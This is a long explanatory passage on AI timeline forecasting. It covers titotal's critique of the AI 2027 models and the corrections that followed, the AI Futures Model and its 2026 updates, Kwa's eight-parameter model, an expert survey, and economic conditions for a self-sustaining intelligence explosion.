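In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It covers only the forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive, and its main target is the faster-than-exponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had described the curve in words, so titotal worked out the equation. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the reduction in each later doubling time, the horizon after time t is

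H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/α. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, this happens 45 months after the start, around the end of 2028. A steady trend would reach Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months in that time, but this curve passes every threshold, however long.

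The starting horizon does not affect this date. As titotal points out, AI could start with a horizon of a nanosecond and need one of a trillion years, and the curve would still put superhuman coding before the end of 2029. The problem affects the whole forecast less, because more than half of the simulated runs used other curves. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, although the most likely date was still in 2026.

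The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last mattered far more than the starting horizon. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45. Yet Lifland and Jurkovic gave no specific reason for 10% and used the same value in every faster-than-exponential run, without allowing for uncertainty.

titotal then ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. The faster-than-exponential curve fitted METR's data poorly once it included the speed-up from AI assistance. The exponential curve came closer but was not a strong fit, partly because its 4.5-month doubling time was much shorter than the 7-month historical average. It was also not really exponential, because the model added the speed-up from AI assistance to every curve.

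The model's assumptions about AI assistance also conflicted with Jurkovic's own estimate that the tools of 2022–2024 had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. Projected back to 2022, the model put the pace of progress at about 0.6, compared with 1.1 at the start of the forecast. This implies that AI tools had made AI progress more than 50% faster in about three years.

The benchmark method also used less data than it appeared to. The simulation code did not include the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic fitted to RE-Bench scores. It used each forecaster's own guess of when AI would saturate the benchmark, and Lifland told titotal that the curve had only informed those guesses. When titotal fitted an S-shaped curve without assuming a ceiling, it showed AI scores already close to their maximum. This is not believable, since about a tenth of human attempts scored above 1.22, but it shows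 that the data were not enough to estimate where scores would level off.

The broadest objection is that very different forecasts fit the data about equally well. METR had only eleven data points, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, given plausible reasons for ignoring some points. Superhuman coding arrived in mid-2026 on the fastest curve and never on the slowest. METR's own steady trend reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. Another pair of curves matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

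### The reply and the corrections

Lifland had already begun to revise the model in May 2025, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. He added uncertainty about how quickly the doubling time shrinks and accounted better for diminishing returns to research. His median forecast for a superhuman coder moved to February 2029 with the time-horizon method and March 2030 with the benchmark method.

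In December 2025, Lifland and colleagues published *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They said that the implausible past speed-ups came from a bug. The code was meant to increase the extra progress due to AI (the speed-up minus 1) by a constant percentage, but it increased the whole speed-up that way instead. Halfway between a speed-up of 1.1 and one of 8.5, the correct value was 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Since AI assistance affected only half of progress, the total pace at that point was about 2 instead of about 1.4.

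Fixing the bug moved Lifland's median by nine months. All the corrections and improvements together moved his time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

Fixing the bug made the faster-than-exponential curve match past data much better and the exponential curve match it worse. Lifland and colleagues admitted that the better match was luck, because they had not tested the model against past data before publishing it. They also gave little weight to the earliest data points, arguing that a two-second horizon for GPT-3 means very little.

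They replied to the criticism about the infinite horizon that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the first doubling time. If doublings get quicker as AI improves, a weaker AI should start with slower ones. For example, an AI with a horizon of about one second is ten doublings behind one with a horizon of 15 minutes. On the same curve, its first doubling would take about 13 months, and its horizon would become infinite after almost 11 years instead of 45 months. This answers the nanosecond example but does not explain why each doubling should take 10% less time.

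Lifland and colleagues relied on a more basic argument for the general shape of the curve. METR measures task length by how long people need, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on its time horizon. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must eventually be faster than exponential. When he spoke to AXRP in August 2026, Lifland gave faster-than-exponential growth a 90% chance, with growth measured against effective compute instead of calendar time.

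The argument depends on how one defines the horizon. In the original forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic doubted that the horizon would ever become infinite, because METR measures how often AI succeeds, not whether it does better than people. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show when the acceleration will begin, and growth could stay close to exponential until AI can do tasks that take people years. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied for the curve, he found the curve too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones.

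### Errors in the arithmetic and doubts about the conclusion

Correcting the arithmetic bug did not overturn the forecast's main claim that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, since a 30% chance is still substantial. But the corrections moved the median by more than two years, which weakened the case for treating 2027 as the expected date. The unused RE-Bench curve did not affect the results, but it made the forecast look more firmly based on data than it was.

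A graph that the authors used to publicise the forecast had a similar problem. In its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. titotal also found that the curve did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that the curve was not representative. People who compared new AI systems with that graph were therefore not testing the forecast.

The choice of curve is a much deeper problem, because correcting the code cannot settle it. On METR's steady trend, superhuman coding arrives in the 2030s unless AI assistance speeds it up, while on the faster-than-exponential curve it arrives within about three years of the starting date even without that assistance. The data available in 2025 could not show which curve was right, so the probability of a superhuman coder by 2027 depended heavily on the forecasters' judgement. Lifland and colleagues accepted that many curves fit the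 data, but argued that an imperfect model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. That is a fair defence of building the model, but it does not make the dates more certain.

None of titotal's objections concerned the calculation of what happens after a superhuman coder arrives. Someone could accept all of them, move the superhuman coder's arrival to 2035, and still expect superintelligence about a year later. That expectation depends on guesses about how many years the work would take humans alone and how much AI would speed it up, and these guesses had even less data behind them.

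In December 2025 the authors added notes to both supplements saying that the forecasts relied substantially on intuitive judgement. At the end of that month they replaced both calculations with a new model. They kept the faster-than-exponential curve, with a median assumption that each doubling takes 8% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before.

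## The AI Futures Model and its changing forecasts

The new model combines the two parts of the AI 2027 forecast, the date of full coding automation and the speed of AI progress afterward, in a single simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the simulation into three stages, all using the same equations. AI first automates coding, then matches the research taste of the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without needing human researchers. Each forecaster chooses a range for every parameter, and the program runs many simulations with values from those ranges. Data support some of the ranges, and the developers describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

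### Automating coding

The coding stage ends with an Automated Coder, AI that codes so well that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To forecast when this will happen, the model again extends METR's trend in time horizons, but measures progress in effective compute instead of months. It estimates how much effective compute each past doubling of the horizon took, then projects the curve forward to find how much is needed to reach a horizon long enough for an Automated Coder. The forecast date is when a company reaches that level, which happens later if chip supplies or hiring slow down and earlier if AI speeds up research.

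The past trend comes from METR's measurements, but the horizon that an Automated Coder needs is a guess. Kokotajlo chose three years of human work and Lifland about 125 years. The shape of the curve is also a judgement. When Kokotajlo replaced his faster-than-exponential curve with a steady exponential and kept everything else the same, the forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034.

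AI also helps with coding before it can do all of it. In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The forecasters fix the curve at two points, using their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today and full automation at the level of the Automated Coder. Doing more of one task barely makes up for doing less of another, so the tasks AI can't do limit the overall speedup almost as strictly as under Amdahl's law. Having a hundred times as many coders helps only about as much as making the existing coders ten times as fast.

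Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can complete. More of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other, but compute would still limit research even if coding labour were unlimited. The forecasters are very uncertain about how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, with a 90% interval from 2 times to 201 times.

### Automating research taste

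Research effort in the model is the number of experiments multiplied by their average value, which depends on research taste. An experiment chosen by a researcher with median taste has a value of 1, while one chosen by a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, has a value of 3.7.

AI's taste is measured on the same scale. Each time effective compute grows by a given factor, AI's taste improves by a fixed number of human standard deviations. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average after these replacements. Better AI makes little difference at first, because it replaces only the weakest researchers. Once AI has better taste than nearly everyone, each further improvement raises the value of almost every experiment. The stage ends when AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning that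 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

The developers estimated how fast AI's research taste improves from how quickly AI systems had moved through the range of human performance on other measures. This evidence is indirect because none of them measured research taste. The developers also had to guess how good AI's taste would be when coding became fully automated. A survey of 12 people gave some support for the assumed differences between human researchers.

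There is no data to check the model against beyond the human range. Kwa, who summarised the model's equations in the discussion after its release, pointed out that under the model a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good, and said he had no idea whether that was right. He also doubted that averaging suits human teams, because a few exceptional people can set the direction for everyone else.

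### Feedback after full automation

Better methods raise effective compute, which improves AI's taste, which produces better methods. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. If S is algorithmic efficiency, the model sets

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β.

A higher β means each improvement makes the next one harder by a larger amount. Let m be the number of times AI's taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Suppose AI has automated all research, the supply of chips is fixed, and coding no longer improves. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, research effort rises by a factor of 2^m and difficulty by a factor of 2^β. Progress therefore speeds up if m is greater than β, a condition the developers call a "taste-only singularity". Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

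With Lifland's median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. If one took six months, the next two would take about seven and nine months. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling was about 30% shorter than the last, so a six-month doubling would be followed by doublings of about four and three months.

The simulations varied widely around these medians. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. Progress can also be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the full model lets the supply of chips keep growing. In the middle simulation, superintelligence arrived five years after the Automated Coder. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's own estimates were shorter, at two years and 18 months, partly because the model leaves out the help AI could give with designing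 and making chips. Kokotajlo had less trust in this part of the model than in the part that predicts when coding will be automated, and he thought little evidence on the later period would appear within a year.

### Why the dates first moved later

With every parameter set to Lifland's median estimate, AI 2027's time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the time horizon grew faster than exponentially, or in September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The new model predicted one in December 2031, three to five years later.

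About two years of the five-year difference came from modeling a smaller AI speedup to research in the period before AI could do all the coding. Part of this change corrected a conceptual mistake. The old calculation assumed that if AI permanently doubled research output, algorithmic efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. In the new equation, extra effort raises the growth rate at first, but S then rises faster too, which makes further progress harder. With β at 0.315, the benefit to growth is gone once efficiency is about nine times what it would otherwise have been. The rest of the two years came from lower estimates of how much AI would help during that period. Half of that reduction came from fixing a bug that Lifland found because of titotal's critique.

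Three other changes each added about a year. The forecasters now expected the leading company's computing power and staff to grow more slowly. They counted experiment compute as an input to research, which the old method had left out. They also updated other estimates, mainly of how fast time horizons grow, which had been slower than expected at an 80% success rate.

So most of the delay came from correcting the model. The developers said that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had. Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjusted the results by hand, each putting their own date for an Automated Coder at least a year after the model's. Lifland did this mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data.

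### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The full model has 33 parameters, and one of them, the rate at which doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 Kwa published a version with eight parameters and no time horizons, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It consists of two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

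f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is again algorithmic efficiency, and S′ is the rate at which it rises. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The equation divides L by 1 − f because people do only the remaining tasks, as in Amdahl's law. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

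In the second equation, C × S is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the distance from E into the share of tasks automated, between 0 and 1. v determines how steeply that share rises as effective compute grows. Under Kwa's range for v, effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%.

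Kwa assumed that AI could do 25–50% of research tasks in January 2026, that algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The median simulation reached 99% automation in 2032.

A rough calculation shows where that date comes from. With mid-range values, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the starting growth rate of 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year, this takes a little under six years, so 99% automation would arrive in the second half of 2031 even without acceleration. The simulations give a slightly later date because ideas get harder to find and growth in compute and staff slows after 2029, and automation only partly offsets these effects. Automating 99% of the work is equivalent to having a hundred times as many staff, but because α is between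 about 0.1 and 0.35, this multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5.

Most of Kwa's simplifications are deliberately cautious:

- Algorithmic efficiency is a direct input, which removes the need to guess what time horizon an Automated Coder requires and rules out a horizon that shoots to infinity.
- AI approaches 100% automation but never gets there, so some human work always remains. In the full model the curve passes 100%, and AI eventually does all the coding.
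- Tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, whereas the full model allows a little substitution.
- Research taste is not a separate skill. The model therefore cannot show the second burst of acceleration that superhuman taste might bring, and it has no forecast of how soon superintelligence would follow.

One of Kwa's simplifications brings the date forward. The full model limits how fast a company with a fixed amount of labour can progress, however much compute it has. Kwa instead multiplied powers of labour and compute together (a Cobb–Douglas function), which removes that limit. Kwa argued that this hardly matters because the ratio of labour to compute changes by only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

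The answer depends mainly on β and v. Raising β to 0.9 delays 99% automation to 2034, and delaying it past 2036 takes both a high β and slow automation. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would produce superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That is a strong claim, given that he described the parameters as basically educated guesses. He could not test the model against the past because there was so little automation before 2025. He also built it from the larger model and used similar projections of compute, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. His model does show that fast growth in compute and steady improvement in methods are enough to produce a date in the early 2030s, without runaway time horizons or superhuman taste.

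### The forecasts during 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026.

| Update | Main change | Kokotajlo's forecast | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model | Automated Coder: late 2029 | Automated Coder: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Automated Coder: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Forecast from coding speed-up | Superhuman AI Researcher: 50% chance before 2029 | Little change |
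| November 2026 | Estimated 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 |

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected. They had assumed that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now used 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, based on his favourable impression of one new model, Claude Opus 4.6. On a steady trend with a four-month doubling time, that cut brings the forecast date for an Automated Coder forward by about six months.

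By August the forecasters wanted to depend less on time horizons, for much the same reasons as Kwa. They turned to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The simple version of the method assumes that the gain over unaided work (the uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

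It is much easier to say how much uplift would amount to full automation than how long a time horizon would. But the present uplift is uncertain, and much of the evidence for its growth came from Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity. The forecasters kept time horizons as a second method and added a third, which extrapolated the growth of AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three. This made him slightly more confident, although he had chosen the inputs to each method.

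The August version also made the simulated company spend time training a new model before it could benefit from better methods. Previously, better methods improved the AI researchers immediately. This delay made the later stages somewhat slower.

### The November update

In early November METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up to about 1.9 times its earlier rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That is a much bigger effect than a labour uplift of 1.7.

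When the forecasters reproduced the AI 2027 story with their model, the story reached this pace around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press report on the update. On this measure, real events were five months ahead of the story. Three months earlier, the same forecasters had judged from a wider set of measures that events were moving at 70–90% of the story's speed.

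To turn the estimate into a date, they kept all the parameter ranges from August and discarded the simulations that did not match the estimated acceleration. In the remaining simulations, the median arrival date of a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

The date is so early because the remaining simulations are unusual in other ways too. In the middle simulation, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026, leaving little of the second stage. Progress also kept accelerating after November as AI took over more of the work. The dates moved later when the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, because in most of the simulations that had passed the first test, AI's contribution was growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

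Simpler extrapolations gave later dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The uplift from AI gained with each ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's measured levels of research automation keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

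The extrapolations of research taste, automation levels and labour uplift leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates earlier. If self-reports are inflated, the labour-uplift date would be later, because real uplift is further from the target than it appears.

After weighing all this, everyone who wrote the update thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

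### What the miss says about the model

Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the group's most aggressive, the August model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Either something unlikely happened, the estimate of 1.7 is too high, or the model was wrong.

The estimate could be too high. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with the same 80% due to AI, the AI-caused acceleration would be about 1.24. 凤凰网 reports that the forecasters themselves warn that published data support the 1.9 much better than the 1.7, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence on AI's share from the public version of METR's report.

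If the estimate is roughly right, the most likely fault is in how the model treats AI's help before full automation. In December 2025, lower estimates of that help contributed to the largest single delay in the forecast. The old calculation contained a bug and ignored diminishing returns, so the correction was justified, but it may have left the model with too little early acceleration. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations, involving both the model's parameters and its structure, but could not reach a firm conclusion.

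This makes the February 2027 median hard to trust. Conditioning works well when the model is sound and only its parameters are uncertain. Here it selects a few simulations whose parameter values lie at the edge of ranges that were largely guesses. In those simulations, rapid coding automation tends to accompany good research taste, partly because the developers built in a correlation between the two. If the real acceleration came from something the model omits, AI's research taste could be much weaker than these simulations imply. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, and the forecasters' own judgement of "likely in 2027" is closer to their results than to a median only three months away.

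Changing one assumption about research taste can also shift the later milestones substantially. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the November model by splitting research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one, which AI can practise because the large run shows whether the judgement was correct. The second is judging whether a better test score means a more useful system, which is much harder to check. The AI Futures Project assumed that taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If both skills improve at that rate, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation over the same amount of progress, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029. The slower rate is also an assumption, but the November evidence doesn't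 rule it out.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But if nobody slowed development, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thought much of the revision was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a fast internal pace for months.

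Even if full automation comes early, progress may not keep accelerating afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the evidence as a strong reason to expect automation sooner and a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion. More capable AI seemed to be adding far more research labour than he had expected, but the evidence on how much that labour achieves without more chips was weaker. It counted against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. It did not test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute limits progress to several times today's pace. Davidson was less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project and was still unsure whether one would happen.

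### A panel that expected decades

In the same year, a much larger group of forecasters gave far later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events). The median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. The middle half of the expert forecast ran from 2039 to 2065.

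The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that does better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Respondents forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which could be some time after its release.

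A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company long before all this was true, so comparing 2027 with 2050 exaggerates the disagreement. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a fairer comparison because it covers nearly all cognitive work. It has to beat top experts, a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but it doesn't have to be on sale. The AI Futures Project gave it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the median expert gave the panel's milestone a 25% chance by 2039.

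The forecasts also make different assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, which makes its dates earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. The panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, and the median respondent gave that only an 80% chance. Combining the median answers without this assumption would put the panel's date in roughly the late 2050s, so the assumption makes the gap between the two forecasts look smaller.

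The panel also answered between 20 April and 11 May, six months before METR's findings, and some of its short-term forecasts were already close to being overtaken. The experts' median forecast for the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. A survey after November would probably produce earlier dates, though the panel had changed its mind slowly before. On a ten-level scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, the experts who answered both times had raised their average by only 0.2 in the previous nine months.

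The date of the survey cannot explain most of the gap, because the two groups were already far apart that spring. In April, Lifland expected an Automated Coder in mid-2030, and a few months earlier he had expected superintelligence about two years after that milestone. Together, these forecasts put superintelligence in the early 2030s, well over a decade before the panel's medians for a less demanding level of ability. The remaining gap reflects a disagreement about whether AI that can do AI research would soon be able to do nearly everything else.

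## The economists' view: when feedback sustains itself

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the original argument for an intelligence explosion. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument assumes each new machine can design a better one in turn.

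Machines could keep improving themselves, as Good predicted, without progress becoming explosive, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In an example from Forethought, a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI has become efficient enough for the same chips to run two copies. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the company needs 2 papers, then 6, then 18. It has one AI researcher for the first doubling, two for the second and four for the third, so progress slows down, with the doublings taking 2, 3 and 4.5 months.

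If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, successive doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months, and so on. In theory, infinitely many would fit into eight months. Good's conclusion therefore holds only if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists had a model of this problem long before AI could do research. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces new technology, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. The AI Futures Model adapts the same equation. If S is again algorithmic efficiency and L is research labour, then

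growth rate of S = δ × L^λ / S^β.

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, and β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

With a fixed number of researchers, the top of the fraction stays the same while the bottom rises, so growth slows. To keep efficiency growing by the same percentage every year, a company has to keep adding researchers.

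Cunningham and colleagues cite Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress took an ever-growing amount of research.

An explosion is still possible if the difficulty of finding ideas rises slowly enough. A useful measure is the return to research, which is the number of times a technology doubles when the total research behind it doubles. In Jones's equation, it equals λ/β. Forethought cites an estimate of about 7 for computer hardware, meaning that each doubling of total research spending halved the cost of computing power about seven times. This estimate may be somewhat too high. The chip industry got these returns without an explosion because its products did not do its research, so it still had to hire more people.

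### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI is different because better methods can add to the research effort that produces the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback must be to cause self-sustaining acceleration, where progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs do not grow.

Suppose a company raises its algorithmic efficiency by 1%, with the same staff and hardware. Its AI becomes c% more capable. Each 1% increase in capability adds u% to research effort, which combines human work, AI work and experiment compute. Research effort therefore rises by u × c%.

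With research effort in place of L in the growth equation, the top of the fraction rises by λ × u × c%. The bottom rises by β%, because the next idea is harder to find. Progress speeds up if the top rises more than the bottom, so λ × u × c must be greater than β. Dividing by β, and writing r for the return to research, gives the condition

r × u × c > 1.

Whether the feedback sustains itself depends on the product of three factors: the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. If the product is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner. If it is below 1, AI still makes research faster than it would otherwise be, but growth fades unless the company adds people or chips.

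Full automation of research does not guarantee that the product is above 1, because the return to research could be too low. The product could also exceed 1 without full automation, if AI added enough research effort while people still did some of the work.

### The September 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on the condition in September 2026. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both grown about threefold a year. They took the efficiency figure from Ho and colleagues' estimate for pre-training and based the effort figure on growth in staff and AI chips. They left out the computing power that companies use to run AI researchers, assuming it was still a small part of research spending. But it was growing very fast; OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding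 had risen 100-fold in six months.

The estimate uses the ECI to measure capability, on a scale where each extra point multiplies capability by the same factor. The trend across past models puts c at about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. This assumes that better methods raise capability as much as an equivalent increase in training compute.

With values of 1 and 6.5, the product exceeds 1 if u is above about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15%.

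Nobody has measured u directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from the 16-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported a fourfold uplift. If every point raised productivity by the same percentage, each raised it by about 9%, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4.

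The product is then about 0.6, too low for self-sustaining acceleration. At these values, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about 50%, but the next doubling requires twice the effort.

The 9% estimate looks too high for two reasons. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. That figure also measures how much faster people work, and labour is only one input to research, so research effort probably rose by less than fourfold.

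But an average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect is increasing. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

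The result is also very sensitive to the other inputs:

| Change to the calibration | Product |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.2 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 0.4 |
| Productivity rose twofold over the 16 points | 0.3 |
| Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 3 ECI points | 0.4 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, and productivity rose twofold | 0.6 |

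The tenfold rate is Ho's best guess for all training, and it alone is enough to reverse the conclusion. The 1.5-fold rate is what Gundlach and colleagues' work implies for small-scale pre-training. The growth rates also come from different periods. The threefold efficiency rate covers 2012 to 2023, while the staff and chip figures are more recent. If research effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, the true return to research was higher than 1.

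The value of c could also fall if hardware stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better methods help only if there is enough training compute to use them. Capability would then stop rising if hardware were fixed, however good the methods became. Some effect of this kind is plausible, because Gundlach and colleagues found that many innovations help mainly in large training runs.

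The calibration came out before METR's November report that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. If AI caused most of that increase, u is probably higher than 9% per point. But the speed-up happened while Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing, so it does not show that progress would keep accelerating without that growth.

The product of 0.6 also leaves out the revenue loop. The fuller condition adds terms for spending on chips and data, and the total has to exceed 1. At the September values, the extra terms would have to contribute about 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate these terms, and they expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

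### Forethought's case for an explosion

Forethought considers a later situation, in which AI already does all the research. It counts software as having doubled when the same chips can do twice as much AI research. By that definition, doubling software always doubles research labour, so u × c equals 1 and an explosion depends only on the return to research, which must be above 1.

To see whether returns have been that high, Forethought used studies by Epoch AI that compare the growth in a field's efficiency with the growth in its research effort:

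| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Forethought considers computer vision the most relevant of these, but even there the 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raised its overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because the studies leave out post-training and much of the gain in AI capabilities. It then cut the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power, and in a software-only explosion that supply would not grow.

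Progress could still be fast at first if the return were below 1. If the first doubling of software took a month and the return was 0.7, each later doubling would take about 35% longer than the one before, but software would still improve about 30-fold in ten months.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, sets out the adjustments one at a time:

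| Step | Return after this step |
|---|---|
| Start with computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count gains in capability as well as efficiency | 2.8 |
| Include post-training | 4 |
| Allow for experiment compute that no longer grows | 3 |
| Allow for hardware that stays at one scale | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy ideas running out by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are guesses, and small changes to them affect the conclusion. For example, Davidson and Houlden doubled the return to account for gains in capability. They based this factor on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. With 1.7 and the same later adjustments, the final return would be about 1.0, which is the threshold.

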